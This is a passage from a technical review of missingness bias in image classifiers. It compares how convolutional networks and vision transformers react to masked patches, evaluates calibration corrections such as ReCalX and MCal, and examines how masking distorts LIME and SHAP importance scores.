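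ViT-S was retrained with dropped tokens rather than black patches, so its result shows only that an ordinary ViT-S already copes with missing tokens, not how much the same network would gain from training on black patches.

Jain and colleagues also extended their main comparison to other convolutional networks, comparing a ResNet-18 with the smaller transformer ViT-T, and an Inception-v3 and a VGG-16 with ViT-S. In each case, the convolutional network showed the bias with black patches, and the transformer largely avoided it with dropped tokens. These results appear only as curves, but they agree with the small spread among the plain networks above.

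An adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed the bias as well. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer even after someone has altered the image in the most harmful way within a fixed limit. Here the limit was a Euclidean distance of 3 from the original image. One might expect such a network to withstand a few black squares, but the limit is small compared with a mask. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, turning a typical pixel black changes each of its three values by an average squared amount of about 0.25. A 16 by 16 patch has 768 values, so blacking it out moves the image by roughly

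$$\sqrt{768 \times 0.25} \approx 14.$$

A single black patch therefore changes the image by more than four times the limit, and 75 patches change it by about 40 times the limit. A model that is robust to small changes in every pixel may not be robust to large changes in some of them.

### Vision transformers with black patches

Before the term "missingness bias" was introduced, Naseer and colleagues showed that vision transformers tolerate black patches much better than ResNet-50 does. They blacked out patches chosen at random, from the foreground, or from the background. Balasubramanian and Feizi summarise this line of work as showing that transformers can keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to chance with only half of the image covered. The transformers still processed the black patches, so token dropping can't explain the difference.

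Training may explain part of the difference between architectures. The transformers in that early work included DeiTs, a family of vision transformers that rely on strong augmentation, so comparing a DeiT with a plainly trained ResNet-50 changes both the architecture and the training recipe. Balasubramanian and Feizi found DeiTs more robust than ResNet-50, even when they used layer masking for the ResNet. They also found DeiTs more robust than plain vision transformers, which they attribute to the augmentation. *TdAttenMix* (2025) repeated the three tests of Naseer and colleagues on DeiT-S, the small version, with a different way of mixing training images. The new recipe gave higher accuracy at every level of masking.

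The comparison by Jain and colleagues avoids most of this problem because their ResNet-50 and ViT-S had the same basic augmentation. ViT-S did better under black-out on all three of their measures, which suggests that architecture itself matters. The two networks still differed in optimisation method and learning schedule, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of self-attention.

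The position of the black squares may have favoured the transformer. They coincided with the patches that ViT-S turns into tokens, so no token contained both visible and black pixels, whereas many of the ResNet-50's filters covered both.

### What token dropping adds

The weights in self-attention explain why token dropping reduces the bias in ViT-S further than black-out does. When the network updates token $i$, the weight of token $j$ depends on a score $s_{ij}$ through the softmax function:

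$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

If a token's attention scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A black patch in the first position would still have a score and a weight, so it would contribute to the result. Removing the first token instead changes the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269, which keeps them in the same proportion and puts nothing in the missing token's place.

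*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) obtains the same effect by setting the attention scores of hidden tokens to a large negative number in every layer, which makes their attention weights practically zero. Unlike Jain and colleagues, it recommends training the model with random masking, or fine-tuning it that way afterwards, so that it behaves sensibly when patches are missing. An ordinary vision transformer is trained only on full sets of tokens, so a much smaller set is unfamiliar even if it contains no false colour.

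The two positions may be compatible. Jain and colleagues show that retraining hardly changes how often ViT-S keeps its predicted label on masked images. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the parts of an input, depend on the model's exact probabilities, so a shift in confidence too small to change the label could still distort them.

The number of missing tokens probably matters too. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* removes one token at a time, about 0.5% of the image, and argues that the shortened input stays within the range of inputs natural to the model. This is plausible when 195 of 196 tokens remain, but it is a much stronger assumption when half of them are missing.

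### Image and text models with the same kind of training

The original CLIP models allow another comparison between architectures because they include both convolutional networks and transformers. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with captions, and they classify a new picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested three of the original models, with 150 to 178 million learned weights each, on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle.

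They covered increasing shares of each picture with grey in five patterns: small dots ("snow"), thin streaks ("rain"), random cells of a 10 by 10 grid, six vertical bars, and one region growing from left to right ("slide"). The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage of what it would be if accuracy never fell.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
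| ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 50.2% | 45.9% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 74.8% |

The transformers do better under every pattern, but only slightly under the slide. A slide has a single long border, whereas snow creates borders all over the picture, so this fits the explanation that false edges do particular harm to convolutional networks. The results also show that transformers do not need masks that line up with their patches to outperform convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 has its largest advantages under snow and rain, even though the snow dots are only one to three pixels wide and many tokens must therefore contain both visible and grey pixels.

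The results come from single runs on a private collection with roughly 30 test images per class. With that many images, the gap of 22 percentage points between ResNet-50x4 and ViT-B/16 under snow is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. Van Woerden and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether masking makes the ResNet predict particular vehicles more often.

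The same study found that training a new classifier on top of a CLIP-type model can make it look less robust. Training only a final classification layer on vehicle pictures raised the clean accuracy of CLIPA ViT-L/14, a larger transformer, from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its relative score under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Van Woerden and colleagues describe this as a loss of robustness.

Multiplying each relative score by the clean accuracy gives the ordinary area under the curve, which was 0.300 before the training and 0.317 after it. The model therefore did not get worse at recognising snow-covered vehicles on average, but its large gain on clean pictures did not carry over to masked ones. Training the whole network instead of the last layer gave a relative score of 44.5%.

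They also report that newer pretraining improves robustness. PE-Core ViT-L/14 averages a relative score of 71.8% over the five patterns, compared with 65.1% for the CLIPA model of similar size. But the PE-Core model takes images 336 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the CLIPA model, so resolution may account for some of the difference.

### One transformer design, several kinds of pretraining

Self-supervised models learn features from images without labels, and a separate classifier then uses those features. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained the same large transformer, ViT-L, with two self-supervised methods. The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden patches, and DINOv3 trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The researchers tested the models by replacing parts of ImageNet pictures with the average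 colour.

One test compared two MAE models, each trained for 500,000 steps, on images with a random half of the patches covered in grey. The first model had all 24 layers from the start. The second began with four and gained the rest early in training by copying existing layers. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 78.8% and 79.7% respectively. On the masked images, the first model classified roughly 41% correctly, about 52% of its clean accuracy, and the second roughly 60%, about 75% of its clean accuracy.

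These two models have the same final architecture and saw the same amount of data, so a change in training that had nothing to do with masks produced a gap of almost 20 percentage points. Part of the gap may reflect better use of the remaining patches rather than a weaker reaction to grey. Token dropping could separate these effects, but Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used only grey patches in these tests. Token dropping should suit MAE models well, since an MAE's encoder receives only visible patches during pretraining.

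They also greyed out either the object or everything around it. The table shows the accuracy of three ViT-L models that had their full depth from the start.

| Pretraining | Clean picture | Background grey | Object grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, 50,000 steps | 65.6% | 34.2% | 12.3% |
| MAE, 500,000 steps | 78.8% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| DINOv3 | 85.3% | 79.4% | 33.2% |

With the object in full view, the MAE model with short training loses almost half of its accuracy, while the DINOv3 model loses only 7%. Architecture can't explain this difference, because all three models have the same design. Some of it may come from real reliance on backgrounds. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* provides evidence for this from token dropping, which adds no grey. For each correctly classified picture, the study compared the most influential token outside the object's box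 with the most influential one inside it. On average, the outside token had 0.35 times as much influence as the inside one in an earlier DINO model, and 0.68 times as much in an MAE model.

The last column is harder to interpret because the masks follow the outline of the object they hide. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues count higher accuracy on these images as greater robustness, but a model could reach 33% by using the surroundings, the outline or both.

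*CODI* (2026) reports a similar dependence on training for another self-supervised method. It masked random patches of each image and classified the image by its nearest neighbours in the model's feature space. The new method's advantage over the comparison model grew as more of the image was masked.

### Bias in a fine-tuned transformer

Sridhar and colleagues later found that token dropping without retraining does not always avoid missingness bias. Their ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on medical images, shifted its predictions toward "healthy" when patches were blacked out. Making the model ignore the hidden patches reduced the divergence only from 0.170 to 0.150 on one of their three image datasets.

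This remaining shift may come from the loss of image content rather than a reaction to the mask. A diagnosis of "healthy" rests on the absence of visible disease, so hiding part of a scan can make that diagnosis more likely even for a model that handles missing patches perfectly. ImageNet has no class defined by the absence of all others, so the same loss of content would not favour one label so consistently. But if the shift comes from the shortened input, the fine-tuning is a likely cause, because it adapted the model to complete images only. In either case, a transformer can still produce skewed predictions when tokens are hidden.

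### Models without measurements of skew

The studies of CLIP and self-supervised models report accuracy, but not class entropy or the most frequent wrong labels. They show that newer models differ in how well they withstand masks, but not whether the errors still favour a few classes. For newer convolutional networks, *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) offers indirect evidence from tests on RegNetY, EfficientNet-V2 and ResNet-50. It found that explanations based on filling the hidden region with replacement values were less robust than explanations based on switching off that region inside the network. This suggests that the fill still affects such networks, but the comparison does not measure their predictions.

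There seem to be no published measurements of class skew for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design and training from transformers. Testing it would be informative because it combines convolution with a strong modern training recipe. There also seem to be no published measurements for multimodal models that answer questions about pictures in words. These models do not have to choose from a fixed list of classes, so a test would first need a way to count their answers.

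## Shifts in confidence and what output corrections remove

Class entropy and the unchanged-prediction rate depend only on the labels a classifier gives masked images. Methods such as LIME use the probabilities, so a mask can distort an explanation even when every label stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives "terrier" a probability of 0.95 before masking and 0.60 afterwards. A researcher will attribute the 0.35 drop to the hidden region, which is right only if 0.60 is a sound estimate of how likely a terrier is, given what is still visible.

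### Calibration on masked images

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Of all the images for which it gives "terrier" a probability of 0.6, 60% should show terriers. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measure the mismatch with the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = E\Big[\sum_k r_k \ln\frac{r_k}{f_k}\Big].$$

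In this formula for the calibration error, $f_k$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$, $r_k$ is the true share of class $k$ among all images that receive the same probabilities, and $E$ averages over the images. A two-class model that is always 90% confident but right only 55% of the time has an error of 0.406. A model that gives each of the thousand ImageNet classes a probability of 0.1% for every image has an error of zero on the balanced validation set, so a well-calibrated model can still make useless predictions.

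The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T=1$, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at $T=2$. A temperature above one makes the model less confident, and one below one makes it more confident. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. One chooses $T$ on held-out images to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln f_y$ for the true class $y$.

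Decker and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, matches images with text. They replaced increasing fractions of each image with zeros or blur and estimated the error from at least 5,000 images. The table gives each model's largest error at any masking level. "One temperature" means ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unmasked images, and ReCalX is their method.

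| Model | Fill | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121 | blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

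Blur reduces the largest error by more than 70% in three of the models but hardly at all in the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's error is also largest when only a little of the image is masked, while the other models' error tends to grow with the masked fraction.

These two oddities probably have the same cause. At low masking levels, little of the image is filled in, so zeros and blur should give similar results, and they do (0.418 and 0.416). A temperature fitted on clean images also cuts the ResNet-50's average error under zeros from 0.224 to 0.060, so much of that error seems to be a general fault rather than an effect of masking. A network that is underconfident on clean images would behave this way, because masking lowers its accuracy and at first brings it closer to its stated confidence. The first column of the table should therefore not be read as a ranking of the four models by missingness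 bias.

For the ViT, by contrast, the temperature fitted on clean images makes calibration worse under both fills. This would happen if the model were slightly underconfident on clean images and overconfident on masked ones, because the fitted temperature would then raise its confidence on both. The calibration error cannot confirm this, since it measures the size of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

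### A temperature for each masking level

ReCalX replaces the single temperature with several. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) spell out the procedure in a shorter workshop paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*.

1. Divide the possible masked fractions into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, take 200 validation images and mask each of them in ten random ways, with a masked fraction inside the range.
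3. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on these 2,000 masked images, using the true labels.
4. When computing an explanation, look up the temperature that belongs to each masked image's fraction and apply it.

This brings the largest error of all four models to 0.03 or less. It needs only a few hundred images. Decker and colleagues found that using more than ten ranges brought little further improvement.

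ReCalX never changes the predicted class, so it leaves the skew toward a few classes unchanged. A network that labels half of its masked pictures "maze" will still do so, but with more appropriate confidence. ReCalX can, however, reduce the effect of bad predictions. If a network is nearly always wrong at some masking level, the fitted temperature will be high and the probabilities almost flat, so the spurious "maze" no longer causes large swings in the output.

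### How calibration error enters an importance estimate

Decker and colleagues also worked out how miscalibration affects importance estimates over a whole dataset. They define the predictive power $v(S)$ of a set of visible regions $S$ as the drop in cross-entropy loss when the model is given $S$ instead of a fully masked image. Let $f_S$ be the model's output when only $S$ is visible, $f_\emptyset$ its output when nothing is, $Y$ the true class, $P_Y$ the class distribution in the data and $H(Y)$ its entropy.

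With a fixed fill colour, all fully masked images are identical and get the same output. The loss on them is

$$H(Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset).$$

When $S$ is visible, the loss consists of the uncertainty that remains after one has seen the model's output, plus a penalty for misstated probabilities:

$$H(Y) - I(f_S;Y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives their result:

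$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)}_{\text{replacement bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S;Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

Only the middle term describes what the visible regions tell the model about the class. Take two equally common classes and a model that calls a fully masked image class A with 90% confidence. The replacement bias is then 0.511. If the model is right 80% of the time when it sees $S$, equally often for both classes, but always states 95% confidence, the information is 0.193 and the calibration error 0.140. The measured predictive power is

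$$0.511 + 0.193 - 0.140 = 0.564,$$

almost three times the information that $S$ really provides.

The replacement bias is the same for every $S$, so it inflates all the values without changing their order, but the calibration error can change the order. A region with 0.25 of information and a calibration error of 0.20 will rank below one with 0.20 of information and an error of 0.05. Temperature scaling can reduce the calibration error without changing the information, because multiplying the scaled logits by $T$ recovers the originals.

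The formula fits masking with a fixed colour better than masking with blur, because a fully blurred picture still contains some information about the class. That information adds a term to the difference in loss.

For single images, Decker and colleagues prove a bound. Let $\phi$ be the list of importance scores for $d$ regions, and $\phi^*$ the list one would get if the model were perfectly calibrated under every mask. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

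$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible regions. They take this to mean that calibration on clean images is not enough for reliable explanations.

The bound is too loose to support that. At 95% probability, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term is 4.90. With the largest measured errors, the ResNet-50's limit is 5.73 before recalibration and 4.92 afterwards. But a Shapley value computed from probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so two values differ by at most 2 and the left side can never exceed 4, however wrong one of the explanations is. The inequality therefore holds at this probability for any model, calibrated or not.

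Averaging over many images gives a stronger bound. For Shapley values, Pinsker's inequality limits the expected left side to $2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$, with no constant added. For the ResNet-50, this limit falls from 0.84 to 0.026. Even 0.026 allows a typical error of 0.16 per region, while the values of the 196 patches sum to at most 1, an average of at most about 0.005 each. The mathematics shows how miscalibration can enter an explanation, but experiments are needed to measure how much harm it does.

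### Explanations before and after recalibration

In one such experiment, Decker and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes after a tiny change to the picture. Lower values are better. They tested three methods on 200 ImageNet images: LIME; Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of masks; and Feature Ablation, which removes one region at a time. The table gives the average sensitivity before and after ReCalX, with masked regions filled with zeros.

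| Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.434 → 1.364 | 0.965 → 0.825 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.174 → 0.952 | 1.465 → 1.125 | 0.716 → 0.602 |
| ViT | 1.498 → 1.155 | 1.399 → 1.279 | 1.041 → 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 → 0.963 | 1.434 → 1.222 | 1.140 → 0.922 |

Every value falls, by 5% to 23%. The reductions are smaller with blur, at 3% to 13%, as expected given that there was less miscalibration to remove. The ResNet-50 had the largest calibration error but improves no more than the others, perhaps because so much of its error is unrelated to masks.

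Since ReCalX removed at least 80% of the largest calibration error in every case, most of the instability must have other sources. One obvious source is the random choice of masks in LIME and Kernel SHAP. Some of the figures also look doubtful. Before recalibration, Feature Ablation's average sensitivity is identical with zeros and with blur, at 0.965 for the ResNet-50 and 1.140 for SigLIP, which is unlikely for two such different fills.

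A stable explanation can still be wrong, so in their workshop paper Decker and colleagues compared Shapley values and LIME scores with two human references. They measured the rank correlation with maps of the regions that people consider important, and the share of positive importance that fell inside the boxes annotators drew around the objects. The correlation for Shapley values rose from 0.164 to 0.240 in a DenseNet, from 0.126 to 0.172 in a ViT and from 0.196 to 0.221 in SigLIP. The gains for LIME were between 0.007 and 0.017. The share inside the boxes rose in all six cases, but by at most 2.4 percentage points.

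Agreement with people is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map should lie partly outside the box. The changes all go in the same direction, which is some evidence, but the correlations remain low.

Decker and colleagues tested the rankings more directly on tabular data by removing the highest-ranked inputs and retraining the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three inputs raised the loss by 24% with the original ranking and by 33% with the recalibrated one, so the inputs ranked highest after recalibration mattered more for prediction. They report no such test for images.

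### Brain scans that turn "healthy"

Masking can change the predicted label as well as the confidence. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 correctly classifies as "tumor". The model keeps that label when only some of the relevant patches are visible, but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, although the tumour is still in view. This is one selected scan, but the general shift toward "healthy" persists even when the masks spare the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. That makes hidden tumours a less convincing explanation for the shift.

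Their correction, MCal, applies a linear map to the logits $z$ of the masked image:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

For $K$ classes, $W$ is a $K$ by $K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ offsets. Sridhar and colleagues keep the network frozen and fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image predicts the label the network gave the clean image. They recommend a separate map for each masked fraction and use 16 maps for images.

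Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can change the predicted class. In a two-class illustration by Sridhar and colleagues, a masked scan gets 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumor", and the correction changes these to 40% and 60%. Subtracting 1.25 from the "healthy" logit is enough to do this. Any positive temperature would keep the "healthy" probability between 50% and 100%, so the scan would still be classified as "healthy".

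They compared MCal with five alternatives on brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). The table gives the divergence between the class shares on masked and clean images. "Retraining" means fine-tuning the network on images in which each patch had a 50% chance of being masked. "Scaling per class" means multiplying each logit by its own factor and adding its own offset.

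| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, black patches | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour in place of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention that ignores hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Scaling per class | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Retraining | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

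MCal removes between 94% and 98% of the skew. Retraining does better on the brain scans and worse on the other two. MCal has the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison, which include medical questions and tables of patient data.

The average colour did less harm than black on ImageNet, but it more than doubles the skew on breast tissue and increases it on brain scans. Black is a natural background colour in brain scans, which may be why the average colour is more out of place there. No fixed colour seems safer for every kind of image.

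The comparison with retraining favours MCal somewhat, because MCal has a separate map for each masked fraction while the retrained network has to handle all of them at once. Sridhar and colleagues found that when MCal uses a single map for all fractions, it usually does worse than retraining. The outcome varied in longer training runs on the tabular data.

Temperature scaling should not change the divergence at all, and on the images it barely does. But on one set of medical questions, the reported value rises from 0.189 to 0.781. No positive temperature can cause that increase, so it must come from an error or a difference in procedure.

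The weak results of scaling per class are puzzling too. With only two classes, a factor and an offset for each logit can produce every decision rule that a full matrix can. Yet on a tabular dataset of benign and malignant breast tumours, scaling per class leaves a divergence of 0.108, while MCal leaves only 0.00002. MCal's advantage there must come from how Sridhar and colleagues fitted the two corrections, for instance from the data or target labels they used, rather than from the shape of the map.

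The divergence does not track individual images, so accuracy matters too. Sridhar and colleagues found that the corrected model's accuracy was comparable to or better than the original model's at each masking level, including on clean images. The map inherits the network's mistakes because it learns from the network's predictions on clean images rather than from the true labels.

### LIME and SHAP after the correction

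On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP explanations with and without MCal. They used a score called sufficiency. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x_{\text{top}}$ the image with only the $k$ most important patches visible, it is

$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\text{top}})_{\hat y}.$$

A low value means the chosen patches are almost enough to sustain the prediction. Values were lower with MCal for both methods, and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the corrected model yields better importance scores.

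The lower values could have other causes. The comparison changes both the explanation and the model, and a model that reacts less to black patches will score better with any ranking, even a random one. A fairer test would evaluate both rankings on the same model. The plotted values reach about 10, so they must be differences between logits rather than probabilities, and a map that shrinks the logits lowers these differences automatically.

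Sridhar and colleagues also report "sensitivity", but unlike Decker and colleagues, they use the term for the drop in the output when the most important patches are removed. MCal reduces this drop, which they reasonably interpret as a sign of a more robust model. However, the smaller drop is not evidence of a better ranking, because removing patches that truly matter should make the output fall further.

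They also show a few brain scans in which LIME gives less importance to border patches after MCal is applied. This change is plausible because tumours seldom lie at the border, but the scans are selected examples.

Both corrections raise the question of which model the explanation describes. Decker and colleagues require a correction to preserve the predicted classes and the information in the output, so that the explanation still applies to the original classifier. MCal is deliberately allowed to change the predicted classes. Its explanations describe the network together with the map, and someone who wants to know why the network alone classifies a partly covered scan as "healthy" would have to turn the map off.

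### Superficial or merely correctable

These results support part of Sridhar and colleagues' claim that the bias is superficial. MCal takes only the logits as input, so if it can recover the label "tumor" from a masked scan, the evidence for the tumour must have reached the last layer, and the network had only added too much to the score for "healthy".

How far this carries over to other classifiers is uncertain. The brain scans have four classes, so each map has only 20 numbers to fit. The bias is also largely a shift toward one class, which an offset can undo. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model, and say that nobody yet knows how it depends on the variety of the data.

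For ImageNet's thousand classes, a full map has 1,001,000 numbers, and each masked fraction would need its own map. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a map with more numbers than training examples will overfit. They recommend either penalizing large weights or using one factor and one offset per class, which would need only 2,000 numbers. In ordinary calibration on ImageNet, fitting a full matrix has already failed to converge. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to make full matrices more practical for many classes.

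An ImageNet ResNet-50 under random black squares would be a much harder test of the claim. Layer masking keeps the network's accuracy above 70% with half of the patches hidden, so the visible patches contain enough evidence to classify most images. It is not known whether that evidence still reaches the logits when the squares are black. If a linear correction brought the accuracy close to 70%, the bias would be superficial in this network too. If the correction only replaced "crossword puzzle" with other wrong labels, the damage would have happened in earlier layers, which no correction of the output can repair.

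## Distortion of importance estimates

Explanation methods such as LIME convert a classifier's outputs on masked images into one importance score per region, so any effect of the mask on the outputs also affects the scores. This is harmless if masking raises every score by the same amount, because the ranking of the regions doesn't change.

### How LIME scores a region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions of any classifier from its outputs alone. Jain and colleagues apply it to images as follows.

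1. Divide the picture into regions, such as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Switch each region on or off at random. For a convolutional network, fill the regions that are off with a replacement value; for a vision transformer, drop their tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the result and record the logit of the class it predicted for the intact picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 masked pictures.
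5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the pattern of regions that are on.

If $s_i$ is 1 when region $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the linear model for $d$ regions is

$$\hat z(s) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i s_i,$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the importance of region $i$. Jain and colleagues fit the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

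The original version of LIME differs by greying out superpixels, predicting the class's probability instead of its logit, and giving more weight to masked pictures that are close to the original. It also limits the explanation to a fixed number of regions, ten in one example. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model of regions can't explain some classifiers, such as one that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the colour is everywhere and no single region is responsible.

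### An illustration with three regions

Suppose a picture consists of three regions in a row, A, B and C, which add 3, 2 and 1 to the logit (invented numbers, for illustration). The table gives the logit for every mask in three cases. In the first, masking only removes content. In the second, each masked region also lowers the logit by 3. In the third, the logit falls by an extra 3 whenever two *neighbouring* regions are masked, as might happen if they merged into a bar that looked like a maze wall.

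| Visible regions | Content only | 3 less per masked region | 3 less per masked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| A, C | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| B, C | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| A | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| none | 4 | −5 | −2 |

With each mask used once and no penalty on large weights, the weight of a region is the average logit when it is visible minus the average when it is masked. The first column gives weights of 3, 2 and 1. The second gives 6, 5 and 4, so every weight rises by 3 and the ranking survives. This holds for any number of regions, because subtracting a constant $c$ for each masked region gives

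$$b + \sum_i w_i s_i - c\sum_i (1-s_i) = (b-cd) + \sum_i (w_i+c)\,s_i.$$

The values in the third column are 4.5, 5 and 2.5, so B ranks above A. B has two neighbours and A has only one, so B is in more of the penalised pairs. On a 14 by 14 grid, the same kind of penalty would add twice as much to a central patch's weight as to a corner patch's.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs. In the third case, the linear model accounts for 92% of the variance but still gives the wrong ranking, so a good fit does not guarantee the right one.

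The ranking can also change even if regions don't interact. A black fill alters a bright region more than a dark one, so the constant $c$ may differ between regions. The weights then become $w_i + c_i$, and a bright but unimportant region can rank above a dark, important one.

A penalty for each border between a visible and a masked region leaves the weights unchanged on average. Each region is masked with probability one half, so it is equally likely to differ from its neighbour whether it is visible or masked. But the penalty makes the logit vary from mask to mask in a way that the linear model can't reproduce, which adds noise to the weights.

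### Agreement between eight colours

Jain and colleagues measured how much LIME's ranking depends on the replacement colour. They used the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For each of 10,000 images, they computed a LIME explanation with every colour, then measured the overlap between the top $k$ regions for all 28 pairs of colours using the Jaccard similarity, as in their MS-COCO experiment.

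The ResNet-50's explanations agreed barely more than random rankings did. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. A uniform penalty per masked patch can't cause this disagreement, even if the penalty differs between colours, because it wouldn't change any of the rankings.

ViT-S with dropped tokens has perfect agreement by construction, because no fill colour enters the computation. This agreement does not show that its explanations are correct, or even that a second run with new random masks would give the same ones.

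The eight colours are also extreme. After normalisation, their average squared difference from a typical photograph's pixels is between 5 and 7, compared with 1 for average grey. Explanations made with two greyish fills might agree better. Jain and colleagues do not report how well two explanations agree when only the random masks differ, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

### How much is sampling noise

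A linear model with 196 weights needs many masked pictures. Let $n$ be the number of masked pictures and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the part of the logit that the linear model can't reproduce. Without a penalty on large weights, each weight has a random error of roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n-d}}.$$

For 196 patches, the error in each weight is about $0.07\sigma$ with 1,000 masked images and $0.11\sigma$ with 500. If masking every patch lowers the logit by 15, the average weight is 15/196, or about 0.08. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the error would be about as large as the average weight. Ridge regression reduces the error by pulling the weights toward zero, but this also shrinks the real differences between patches.

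In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured this instability by running LIME with ten different random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet pictures. At the default settings, the top 20 regions from different seeds had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masked copies of each picture.

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to how LIME weights pictures by their closeness to the original. In their formula, a picture with $h$ masked regions has the weight $e^{-h/\sigma_k^2}$, where $\sigma_k$ is 0.25 by default. Masking a single region reduces the weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, and masking half of 20 regions reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. The penalty on large importance scores then dominates the fit and pushes the scores toward zero. LIME was more stable when they gave all pictures the same weight.

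The figure of 0.4 shows that two LIME explanations can disagree a great deal even when the colour does not change. It is not a noise level for the colour experiment, because Jain and colleagues mention no such weighting.

A stable explanation can still be uninformative. One of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues propose draws masks in proportion to those weights, and they report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 samples. By their formula, however, this method would mask a given region about once in nine million draws at the default setting. Nearly all the samples would be the unmasked image, and the explanations would be stable because they contained almost no information.

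### Removing the highest-ranked regions

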